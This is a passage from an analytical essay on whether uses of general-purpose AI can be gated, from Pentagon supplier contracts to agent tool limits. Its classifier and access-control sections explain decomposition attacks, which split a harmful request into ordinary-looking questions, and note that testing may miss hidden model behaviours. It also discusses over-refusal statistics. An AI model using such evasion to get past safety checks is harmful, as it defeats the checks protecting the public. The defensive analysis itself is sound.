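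Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In June, according to MeriTalk, Michael said the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its switch to other suppliers. He also said it was deploying OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini across classified networks with little disruption.

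### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. The extracts it published permit all lawful purposes but also include limits similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI said the Pentagon would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for certain high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons but requires testing, senior review for some systems, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon that complies with the directive could therefore be allowed under the contract, whereas Anthropic's term would have barred Claude from lethal autonomous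 warfare even if the weapon had passed every review. OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting the directive.

On surveillance, OpenAI first relied on existing law, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which did little to limit practices such as buying location data. After criticism, it added in early March that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. As written, this comes close to Anthropic's ban, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else.

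OpenAI also described technical limits. It would run its models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keep control of its own safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, but his doubt is reasonable because outsiders can't see how those systems work on classified tasks.

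Less is public about the other suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems a few days before OpenAI's deal. Hegseth's memorandum applies to every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Google has probably agreed to something similar. Under such a term, the military must still follow the law, but the supplier adds no limits of its own.

| How a supplier can limit use | Example | Main weakness |
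|---|---|---|
| Its own contract term | Anthropic's two bans | The supplier may never learn of a violation |
| Reference to existing law or policy | OpenAI's term on autonomous weapons | It permits whatever the law or policy permits |
| Technical control | OpenAI's cloud deployment and safety systems | The customer may not trust a supplier that can block its work |

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

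Anthropic could not have enforced its two bans by monitoring the Pentagon's use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends when it delivers the model. It cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the software that produces them can't block anything.

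Training is the only safeguard that stays with a delivered model. Anthropic could train Claude Gov to refuse obvious requests for mass surveillance, but many would not be obvious. A request to match phone numbers to names and addresses looks the same whether the numbers belong to a foreign spy ring or to everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. Similarly, a model that finds vehicles in drone footage cannot determine whether an officer will check the result before somebody fires. Military secrecy makes the recruiter's problem worse by hiding the context from the supplier as well as from the model.

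As with a downloaded model, Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only from other people. A supplier that hears rumours about an operation can check them only by asking, and Anthropic's experience after the Venezuela raid suggests that asking is risky. The Pentagon treated a question as evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its software.

A cloud deployment like the one OpenAI described could give a supplier more information, if its staff may see the prompts or the results of its filters. But more access also means more power to interfere. The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's influence over future versions of Claude as part of the risk, and a company that can block a request during an operation has far more direct influence. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that makes its limits easier to enforce could therefore become easier to designate.

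The Pentagon can more easily check the supplier. It and its cloud providers test each new Claude model on realistic prompts before anyone uses it, and they decide when to install it. These tests can reveal whether a model refuses common military tasks, but they are less likely to find a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Testing cannot remove that part of the Pentagon's fear, which applies to every supplier's models.

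A cleared inspector inside the government could check whether the Pentagon respects the limits in its contract. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so the inspector could examine the flagged prompts and report the findings to Congress without disclosing any operation to Anthropic. The inspector would need real independence from the defence secretary. The scores would also have to detect surveillance that looks like routine analysis, which a system designed to spot harmful prompts may not do.

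## Whether uses can be gated when they cannot be listed

Every gate described so far starts with somebody writing down a purpose, such as finding collapsed lungs, landing in fog or tracking Americans. A sceptic could argue that this has to fail for general-purpose AI systems:

1. Nobody can list everything that people will do with such a system.
2. A gate needs a list, because whoever checks a use has to compare it with something.
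3. The same output can serve a good purpose or a bad one, so the output does not reveal the use.

Clearly, nobody can list all the uses of these systems. That is one of three premises behind the view that companies and regulators cannot gate the uses and that the lists they publish are mostly for show. The other two premises are only partly true.

### Bans and approvals need different lists

A ban requires only a list of bad uses. Klyman thinks the rules for 3D printers, which can also make almost anything, are among the closest precedents for AI companies' policies. Some public libraries let visitors use a 3D printer but forbid them to print ghost guns (untraceable homemade firearms), sex toys or swastikas. The libraries can do this without anticipating everything else people might want to print.

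Default deny, which blocks any use not approved in advance, requires a list of good uses. The FDA cannot authorise an indication that no company has written down, and an AI company that applied default deny to an assistant would have to approve letters to landlords, birthday poems and every other use it wanted to allow. The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger against default deny than against bans.

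Lists of bad uses are incomplete too. The developers' policies that Klyman compared contained 127 different restrictions between them. Every developer left out at least 58, although catch-all clauses covered some of the missing ones.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains which kinds of conduct a legislature can usefully ban in advance. Hart uses the example of killing, which happens in very different circumstances, hardly any of which change our view of it. The exceptions, such as self-defence, are easy to describe, so a legislature can ban killing outright instead of imposing a vague duty to respect life.

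Child sexual abuse material passes the same test, which helps explain why the EU could leave a consent condition out of its ban on AI systems that generate it. Emotion recognition does much worse, because it may be acceptable in a call centre that wants to help angry customers, or for an employee with autism, but unacceptable in a job interview. The more a use's acceptability depends on circumstances, the more exceptions the drafters have to foresee, and the closer they come to having to list the good uses.

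### What a list misses

Even a good list leaves some cases unclear. Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of law. Rules of interpretation can reduce it but cannot remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

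Hart traced the difficulty to two human limitations. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. For example, legislators who banned vehicles from a park to keep it quiet may never have considered whether that quiet matters more than a child's enjoyment of a toy car.

After the Grok scandal, legislators who wanted to ban AI systems that digitally undress strangers on request had to settle questions the old list had never raised, such as what counts as consent and whether to exempt artistic nudes.

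Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought Hart had underestimated the problem. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how Fuller replied with the example of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule, even in a seemingly clear case, without knowing its purpose.

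An AI developer could face a similar case if a user records a meeting at work and asks an assistant whether her boss sounded angry. The wording of the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work seems to cover her request. But legislators adopted the ban partly because employers have power over their staff, and here the employee is the one using the software. Their other reason, that the science is doubtful, still applies. A judge could weigh these reasons against each other, but a classifier trained to flag emotion recognition at work would probably just block the request.

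Hart also warned against the opposite mistake of fixing a word's meaning once and applying it mechanically. A legislature that does this settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". If Claude Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, as one immunologist complained, that was a crude version of the same mistake.

Lists can still be useful. Schauer explains that Hart was arguing against legal realists, some of whom studied mostly difficult appeals and so thought the law was far less certain than it is. People rarely litigate questions with obvious answers, so the disputes that reach a court are an unusual sample. Critics of AI policies also tend to collect borderline cases. Employees who wonder about their boss's voice may be far outnumbered by people who openly ask for a phishing email.

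### What broad wording costs

Drafters can close many gaps with broader wording, such as a ban on all "harmful" uses. Legal theorists call such wording a standard, like "drive at a reasonable speed", and distinguish it from a rule, like "drive no faster than 50 km/h". A standard can cover uses that nobody foresaw, which weakens the sceptic's claim that a gate needs a list.

Broad wording shifts work from the drafter to the people who interpret and apply it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, because the drafter has to decide the answers beforehand. Standards usually take more work to use, because each person has to guess what the words require, and a judge later has to decide whether the guess was right.

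Suppose a developer would spend $500,000 working out exactly who must review medical advice from apps built on its model. If it writes "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" instead, it saves that money, but each app maker spends $2,000 on a lawyer's opinion. The detailed rule is cheaper overall once more than 250 companies need an answer. In general, a detailed rule that costs *D* more to write and saves *c* per use pays for itself after *D*/*c* uses. Large AI developers have so many customers that they should often prefer detailed rules for common situations and keep broad wording for rare ones.

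Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A vague ban may therefore deter the wrong people. For example, a cautious clinic might drop a useful product because its lawyers are unsure whether the ban covers it, while a reckless seller of miracle cures goes ahead without asking a lawyer.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is set, so the crudeness that critics often object to in rules need not come from writing them in advance. A ban on "weapons design" may catch a museum's model cannon because the ban is short. A longer rule, also written in advance, could exempt the museum.

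Legislators can also set a standard and let someone else supply the details. Hart describes laws that require "safe systems of work" and leave an agency to define this for each industry. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) applies the same idea to AI, separating how specific a requirement should be from who should specify it. The EU similarly required "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against sexual images, so companies have to guess what the AI Office will expect.

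A model that uses its own judgement changes Kaplow's accounting, because it can apply a standard in every conversation at almost no cost. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in *Claude’s Constitution*, generally prefer judgement to strict rules because strict rules don't cover every situation. They favour firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where the model's judgement may be unreliable, or where people would otherwise have an incentive to persuade it to give way. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* adds that firm rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test. This division seems sensible, but Anthropic's customers cannot read the model's judgements in advance, so a business planning a product still needs written rules.

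### Choosing a default for unlisted uses

Some uses will remain that neither the list nor the broad wording clearly covers, and the developer needs a default for them. Let *p* be the chance that such a use is harmful, *H* the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit if it isn't. Allowing the use brings an expected harm of *pH* and an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. The developer should deny it when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

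If the harm is 100 and the benefit is 1, the developer should deny the use when the chance of harm exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. About 99 of every 100 people it denies right at that threshold would have done nothing wrong. The threshold changes greatly with the size of the harm relative to the benefit.

| Harm compared with benefit | Deny if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
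| 100 times as large | 1% |
| 10,000 times as large | 0.01% |

Askell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about weapons of mass destruction without giving numbers. They do not want Claude to provide substantial help with making dangerous chemicals or biological weapons, even if the user is probably a vaccine researcher, because the risk of helping an attacker is too high. A developer can set different defaults for different fields, for example by denying unlisted uses in virology and permitting them in cooking.

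A developer can also require a check before allowing a use. Suppose the check stops 90% of harmful uses, and the time and trouble it takes reduce each legitimate user's benefit by a tenth. With *H* at 100 and *B* at 1, the check is better than free access when *p* is above about 0.1%, and better than a ban when *p* is below about 8%. Between those values, a developer that considered only free access or a ban would miss the best of the three options.

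These formulas are hard to apply. The developer rarely knows *p* for a use that nobody has thought of. It also has to count only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If four out of five attackers could get the same help from a downloadable model, the preventable harm falls from 100 to 20 and the threshold rises to almost 5%. Finally, the developer has a reason to underestimate *p*, because it profits from sales while others may suffer the harm.

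### What a request can reveal

The sceptic's remaining premise is that the same output serves good and bad purposes. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so does someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Wybitul argues that content alone cannot settle such cases, because users can lie about themselves.

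Current models have trouble even when the wording reveals the purpose. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write 115 sets of requests and had four people check them. Each set contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, along with four rewordings of the ambiguous one. The versions match in subject, type of task, level of detail and difficulty, so a model that treats them differently is probably responding to the stated intent.

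Uppaal and colleagues counted how often each model was safe on all three versions of a task, which an average safety rate doesn't show. A model that answers 90% of requests safely could be safe on all three versions in 90% of sets, if its failures fall in the same sets, or in only 70%, if each failure falls in a different set. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Meta's much smaller 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 was safe across whole sets more often. Models were also less consistent when users asked for explanations or help with a fault than when they asked for a plan. This matters because an explanation of why something fails can be as useful to an attacker as instructions.

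General answers to ambiguous requests were not always safe, because they can still reveal a weak point or explain how an attack works. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that one concretely. If someone asks how thieves get past a certain lock, the model could explain how to choose a better lock.

Newer models have since replaced several of the 20 tested, and one of those 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the answers. The benchmark is also easier than real life in one important way, because a careful criminal would hide a malicious purpose.

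#### A limit that better software cannot remove

There is a mathematical limit on how well software can separate permitted uses from prohibited ones if it reads only the request. Suppose requests come in three types, and users with permitted purposes make them in different proportions from users with prohibited purposes.

| Type of request | Share of permitted requests | Share of prohibited requests | Smaller share |
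|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Technical question | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Detailed instructions | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The total variation distance between the two groups is half the sum of the differences between their shares, here ½ × (0.80 + 0.22 + 0.58) = 0.80. It ranges from 0, when both groups make the same requests in the same proportions, to 1, when they never make the same request.

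Kandasamy, Bai and Fu (2023), in *Hypothesis testing and Le Cam’s method*, prove that for any test,

false-positive rate + false-negative rate ≥ 1 − distance.

The false-positive rate is the share of permitted requests that the software refuses, and the false-negative rate is the share of prohibited requests that it allows. In this example, their sum cannot fall below 0.20.

The software must either refuse or allow each type of request. If it refuses technical questions, it wrongly blocks 0.08 of permitted requests. If it allows them, it misses 0.30 of prohibited ones. It does best by accepting the smaller error for each type, which means allowing general questions and refusing the rest. The smaller errors add up to 0.20, with an error rate of 10% for both permitted and prohibited requests. A bigger classifier can't do better unless it finds something in the requests that distinguishes users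 within a type.

That may still be the wrong policy, because the sum weights both rates equally. If one request in 1,000 is prohibited, then about 0.01% of general questions, 0.4% of technical questions and 2.9% of requests for detailed instructions are prohibited. At the earlier threshold of 1%, the developer should refuse only requests for detailed instructions. It would then block 2% of permitted requests and miss 40% of prohibited ones.

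Attackers can also reduce the distance by changing what they ask. If half of those who wanted detailed instructions switch to general questions, the prohibited shares become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The distance drops to 0.50 and the smallest possible sum of errors rises to 0.50. Wybitul describes the extreme case, a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful request into a series of ordinary questions. Each question looks like those students ask.

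#### Why facts about the user help

The limit applies only to the information the software has. Suppose the developer adds an identity and affiliation check that everyone takes when required, and that 90% of permitted users and 2% of prohibited users can pass it, regardless of what they ask.

| Who needs to pass the check | Permitted requests refused | Prohibited requests allowed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
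| Nobody; the software refuses technical questions and detailed instructions | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Only people who want technical answers or detailed instructions | 1% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Everyone | 10% | 2% | 12% |

Checking only those who ask for sensitive material mainly helps legitimate users, who now get answers that the software would have refused. It also lets a few more attackers through, because 2% of them pass the check. Checking everyone catches far more attackers but stops a tenth of ordinary users from getting answers to ordinary questions.

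Extra information cannot raise the lowest possible sum of errors, because the developer could always ignore it. But it helps only if researchers and attackers differ in it, so a check that equal shares of both can pass would be useless, however strict. The figures in the table also assume that attackers do not steal or buy verified accounts.

### Gates that do not start from a use

Regulators and developers can also gate something other than the use itself. Each alternative below replaces the endless list of uses with something shorter, but only liability almost removes the need for a list.

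| What the gate depends on | What somebody still has to define beforehand | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Which abilities are dangerous, and how much is too much | The same ability serves attackers and defenders |
| The user | Sensitive subjects, and the proof needed for each | It costs privacy and excludes people without credentials |
| The deployed product | What the product does and for whom | People can use a general assistant instead |
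| Tested competence | Which skills to test, and under what conditions | A competent system is also more useful to an attacker |
| Liability after harm | A general duty of care | Some harm is too large to pay for or too hard to trace |

#### Dangerous capability

A government can require safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network, whatever its developer says the model is for. This approach doesn't require anyone to predict what customers will want to do with the model.

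Measuring danger is hard, so legislators have mostly measured the computation used for training. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set one of 10²⁶. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 also used a training cost of $100 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds as a practical compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure.

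*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) objects that such laws assume models improve mainly because developers make pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training, ever bigger. By early 2025, developers were also achieving large gains in other ways, so a model below the threshold can be more capable than one above it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against regulating individual models at all, because developers constantly update them and frontier models are soon outdated. It proposes regulating the company instead, which gives the regulator a more stable target but might overlook a small company that builds something dangerous.

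These criticisms weaken the case for using training computation as a measure more than the case for capability gates. Testers can measure some abilities directly, for example by letting a model attack a simulated network. The harder problem is deciding which requests to allow once a model has shown such an ability. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is useful to both the hospital and people who want to extort it. A capability test can show when a developer needs strong safeguards, but those safeguards still have to distinguish legitimate users from attackers.

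#### The user

Wybitul proposes that the developer make access to sensitive knowledge depend on proof of who the user is, much as trusted-access programmes in cybersecurity already do. Experts would divide a field into categories. In pathogen biology, for example, basic knowledge would be open to all, instructions for CRISPR gene editing would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. When a model drafts an answer, the system would classify the draft and check the user's credentials. It could then show the answer, ask for more proof or refuse. In doubtful cases, it might answer but keep a more detailed log.

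Wybitul's best argument concerns requests that a model already refuses. If the developer asks for proof only in those cases, legitimate users lose nothing, since they can still accept the refusal. The check need not reduce safety if it is strict enough to keep out nearly all attackers.

Stopping decomposition attacks is more burdensome, because the developer would have to put some freely available answers behind a check. Wybitul estimates that even a clumsy system that checked everyone who asked about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and notes that Anthropic's classifiers at the time wrongly refused around 0.5%. The comparison looks less favourable now that Anthropic has cut its refusals to 0.05% of traffic. But a one-off identity check, which Wybitul estimates would cost under $2 per user, is a much smaller burden than a refusal.

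Wybitul accepts that the system creates risks of surveillance and leaks, because it would link people's names to their questions. It could also exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificates, and he suggests that developers approve such people individually. He also concedes that some harmful projects may break down into pieces of knowledge that are all needed for harmless work. Any category that covered such a project would then also cover a large part of the science, and this difficulty may matter more in the long run.

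Wybitul also sketches a way to build the gate into the model. Developers would store virology knowledge in a separate module that switches on when the model needs it, and the system would then check the user's permission. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module off would also lose access to the knowledge. The design would not rely on an outside filter, which may be less capable than the model it monitors. The idea was untested when he proposed it.

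#### The deployed product

A regulator can examine each product built on a general model instead of regulating the model itself. This works well when the design limits what the product can do, as with UpDoc's insulin tool, whose dosing rules come from a health care provider, but poorly when the product is an open-ended text box with a medical name.

The maker of the product may know too little about the model inside it. Onitiu and colleagues point out that many openly available language models would count as "software of unknown provenance" under the technical standard for medical software, and the device maker would have to analyse a component that somebody else built. They conclude that the models' developers need to supply better documentation.

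A product gate also does not stop people from using a general assistant instead. If approval makes a medical chatbot expensive or delays its release, patients will keep asking the assistant their medical questions.

#### Tested competence

An authority could also permit whatever a system has been shown to do well. Aviation's operational design domains and the FDA's proposed competency tests follow this approach. Onitiu and colleagues likewise propose starting from what a medical model can do and having its maker explain why the remaining errors are tolerable for particular tasks.

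They criticise tests made up of exam questions, quoting a critic's remark that practising medicine "does not consist of answering medical questions". They warn that a model with excellent exam results may serve patients badly if their symptoms do not match the textbook. More realistic tests can partly address this, but the authority still has to assume that a system that does well on the sample will do well on the rest.

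Competence is also the wrong thing to measure if the worry is misuse. A system that passes every chemistry test is less likely to give a student a dangerous wrong answer, but it is also more useful to a poisoner. Competence tests suit uses where the main danger is error, such as medical advice, but a separate gate is needed where the main danger is the user's purpose.

#### Liability after harm

A legislature could let people use a system as they like and make somebody pay for harm caused by carelessness. Hart describes negligence law as a way to deal with conduct too varied for specific rules. The law requires reasonable care, and a court later decides what that meant in the circumstances. By then the court knows the facts the drafters could not foresee, so liability avoids most of the sceptic's argument.

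Kaplow's analysis suggests that people learn what a standard required only after they have acted, so they are less likely to have met it. Past judgments gradually make the standard clearer, but courts are slow, and a developer may have replaced a model several times before a judge rules on it.

Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a hundredth of what the risk would justify on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insured, but not if nobody can trace the harm, as when an unknown user writes a convincing scam with one of several similar models. Liability works best for frequent,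 limited harms with an identifiable cause, such as bad advice from a financial app.

### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent works towards a goal in a series of steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses most of the steps, so the user's declared purpose is a less reliable guide to what the system will do.

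Suppose the recruiter stops asking separate questions about her interview videos and tells an agent to find the best candidate. Her goal is lawful if she meets the requirements for high-risk uses. But the agent might send the videos to a service that scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces. A check on her request would not have caught this, because she never asked for emotion recognition. The EU's ban applies whether or not the employer intended to break it, so she may be responsible for a use she did not choose.

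An agent can also produce a decomposition attack by accident. It normally divides a large task into small ones, and it may hand them to different tools or to other models. The service that scores faces receives only a video clip, so it has no more information than if a film student had sent it.

The company that runs the agent has much more information. It can record the goal, the plan and every tool the agent used, so it could notice that the clip came from a folder of job interviews. This full record may distinguish permitted from prohibited tasks far better than any single step does, so developers should check an agent's plan and accumulated actions as well as each request.

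Checking each step also produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a task of 500 harmless steps has a 39% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). An error rate that few people would notice in a chat could therefore make long tasks unreliable. Pausing so the agent can ask the user or try another route does less damage than ending the task.

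An employer cannot list everything an agent might do, but it can list the tools the agent may use and deny the rest. The recruiter's agent could have access to the calendar and the applicants' written answers but not to the videos. This practical form of default deny works as long as the tools are narrow. A web browser or a program that runs code can serve almost any purpose, so an employer that permits either one again faces uses it cannot list.

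A developer can also limit actions by their effects. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked to as part of a longer task. Applying that limit doesn't depend on knowing the user's purpose, but it still requires judgement, because people often want things that cannot be undone. For example, an employer may be legally required to permanently delete old job applications.

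The formula for unlisted uses may help decide how to treat such steps. If the agent drafts a rejection letter that turns out to be wrong, the recruiter can correct it, so *H* is small and the agent can go ahead. She cannot take back a letter sent to 399 applicants, so it is worth requiring her to confirm before the agent sends it, which takes a minute, even if the agent is rarely wrong. But confirmation only helps if she reads what she confirms, and if the agent asks fifty times a day, she will get used to clicking yes without reading.
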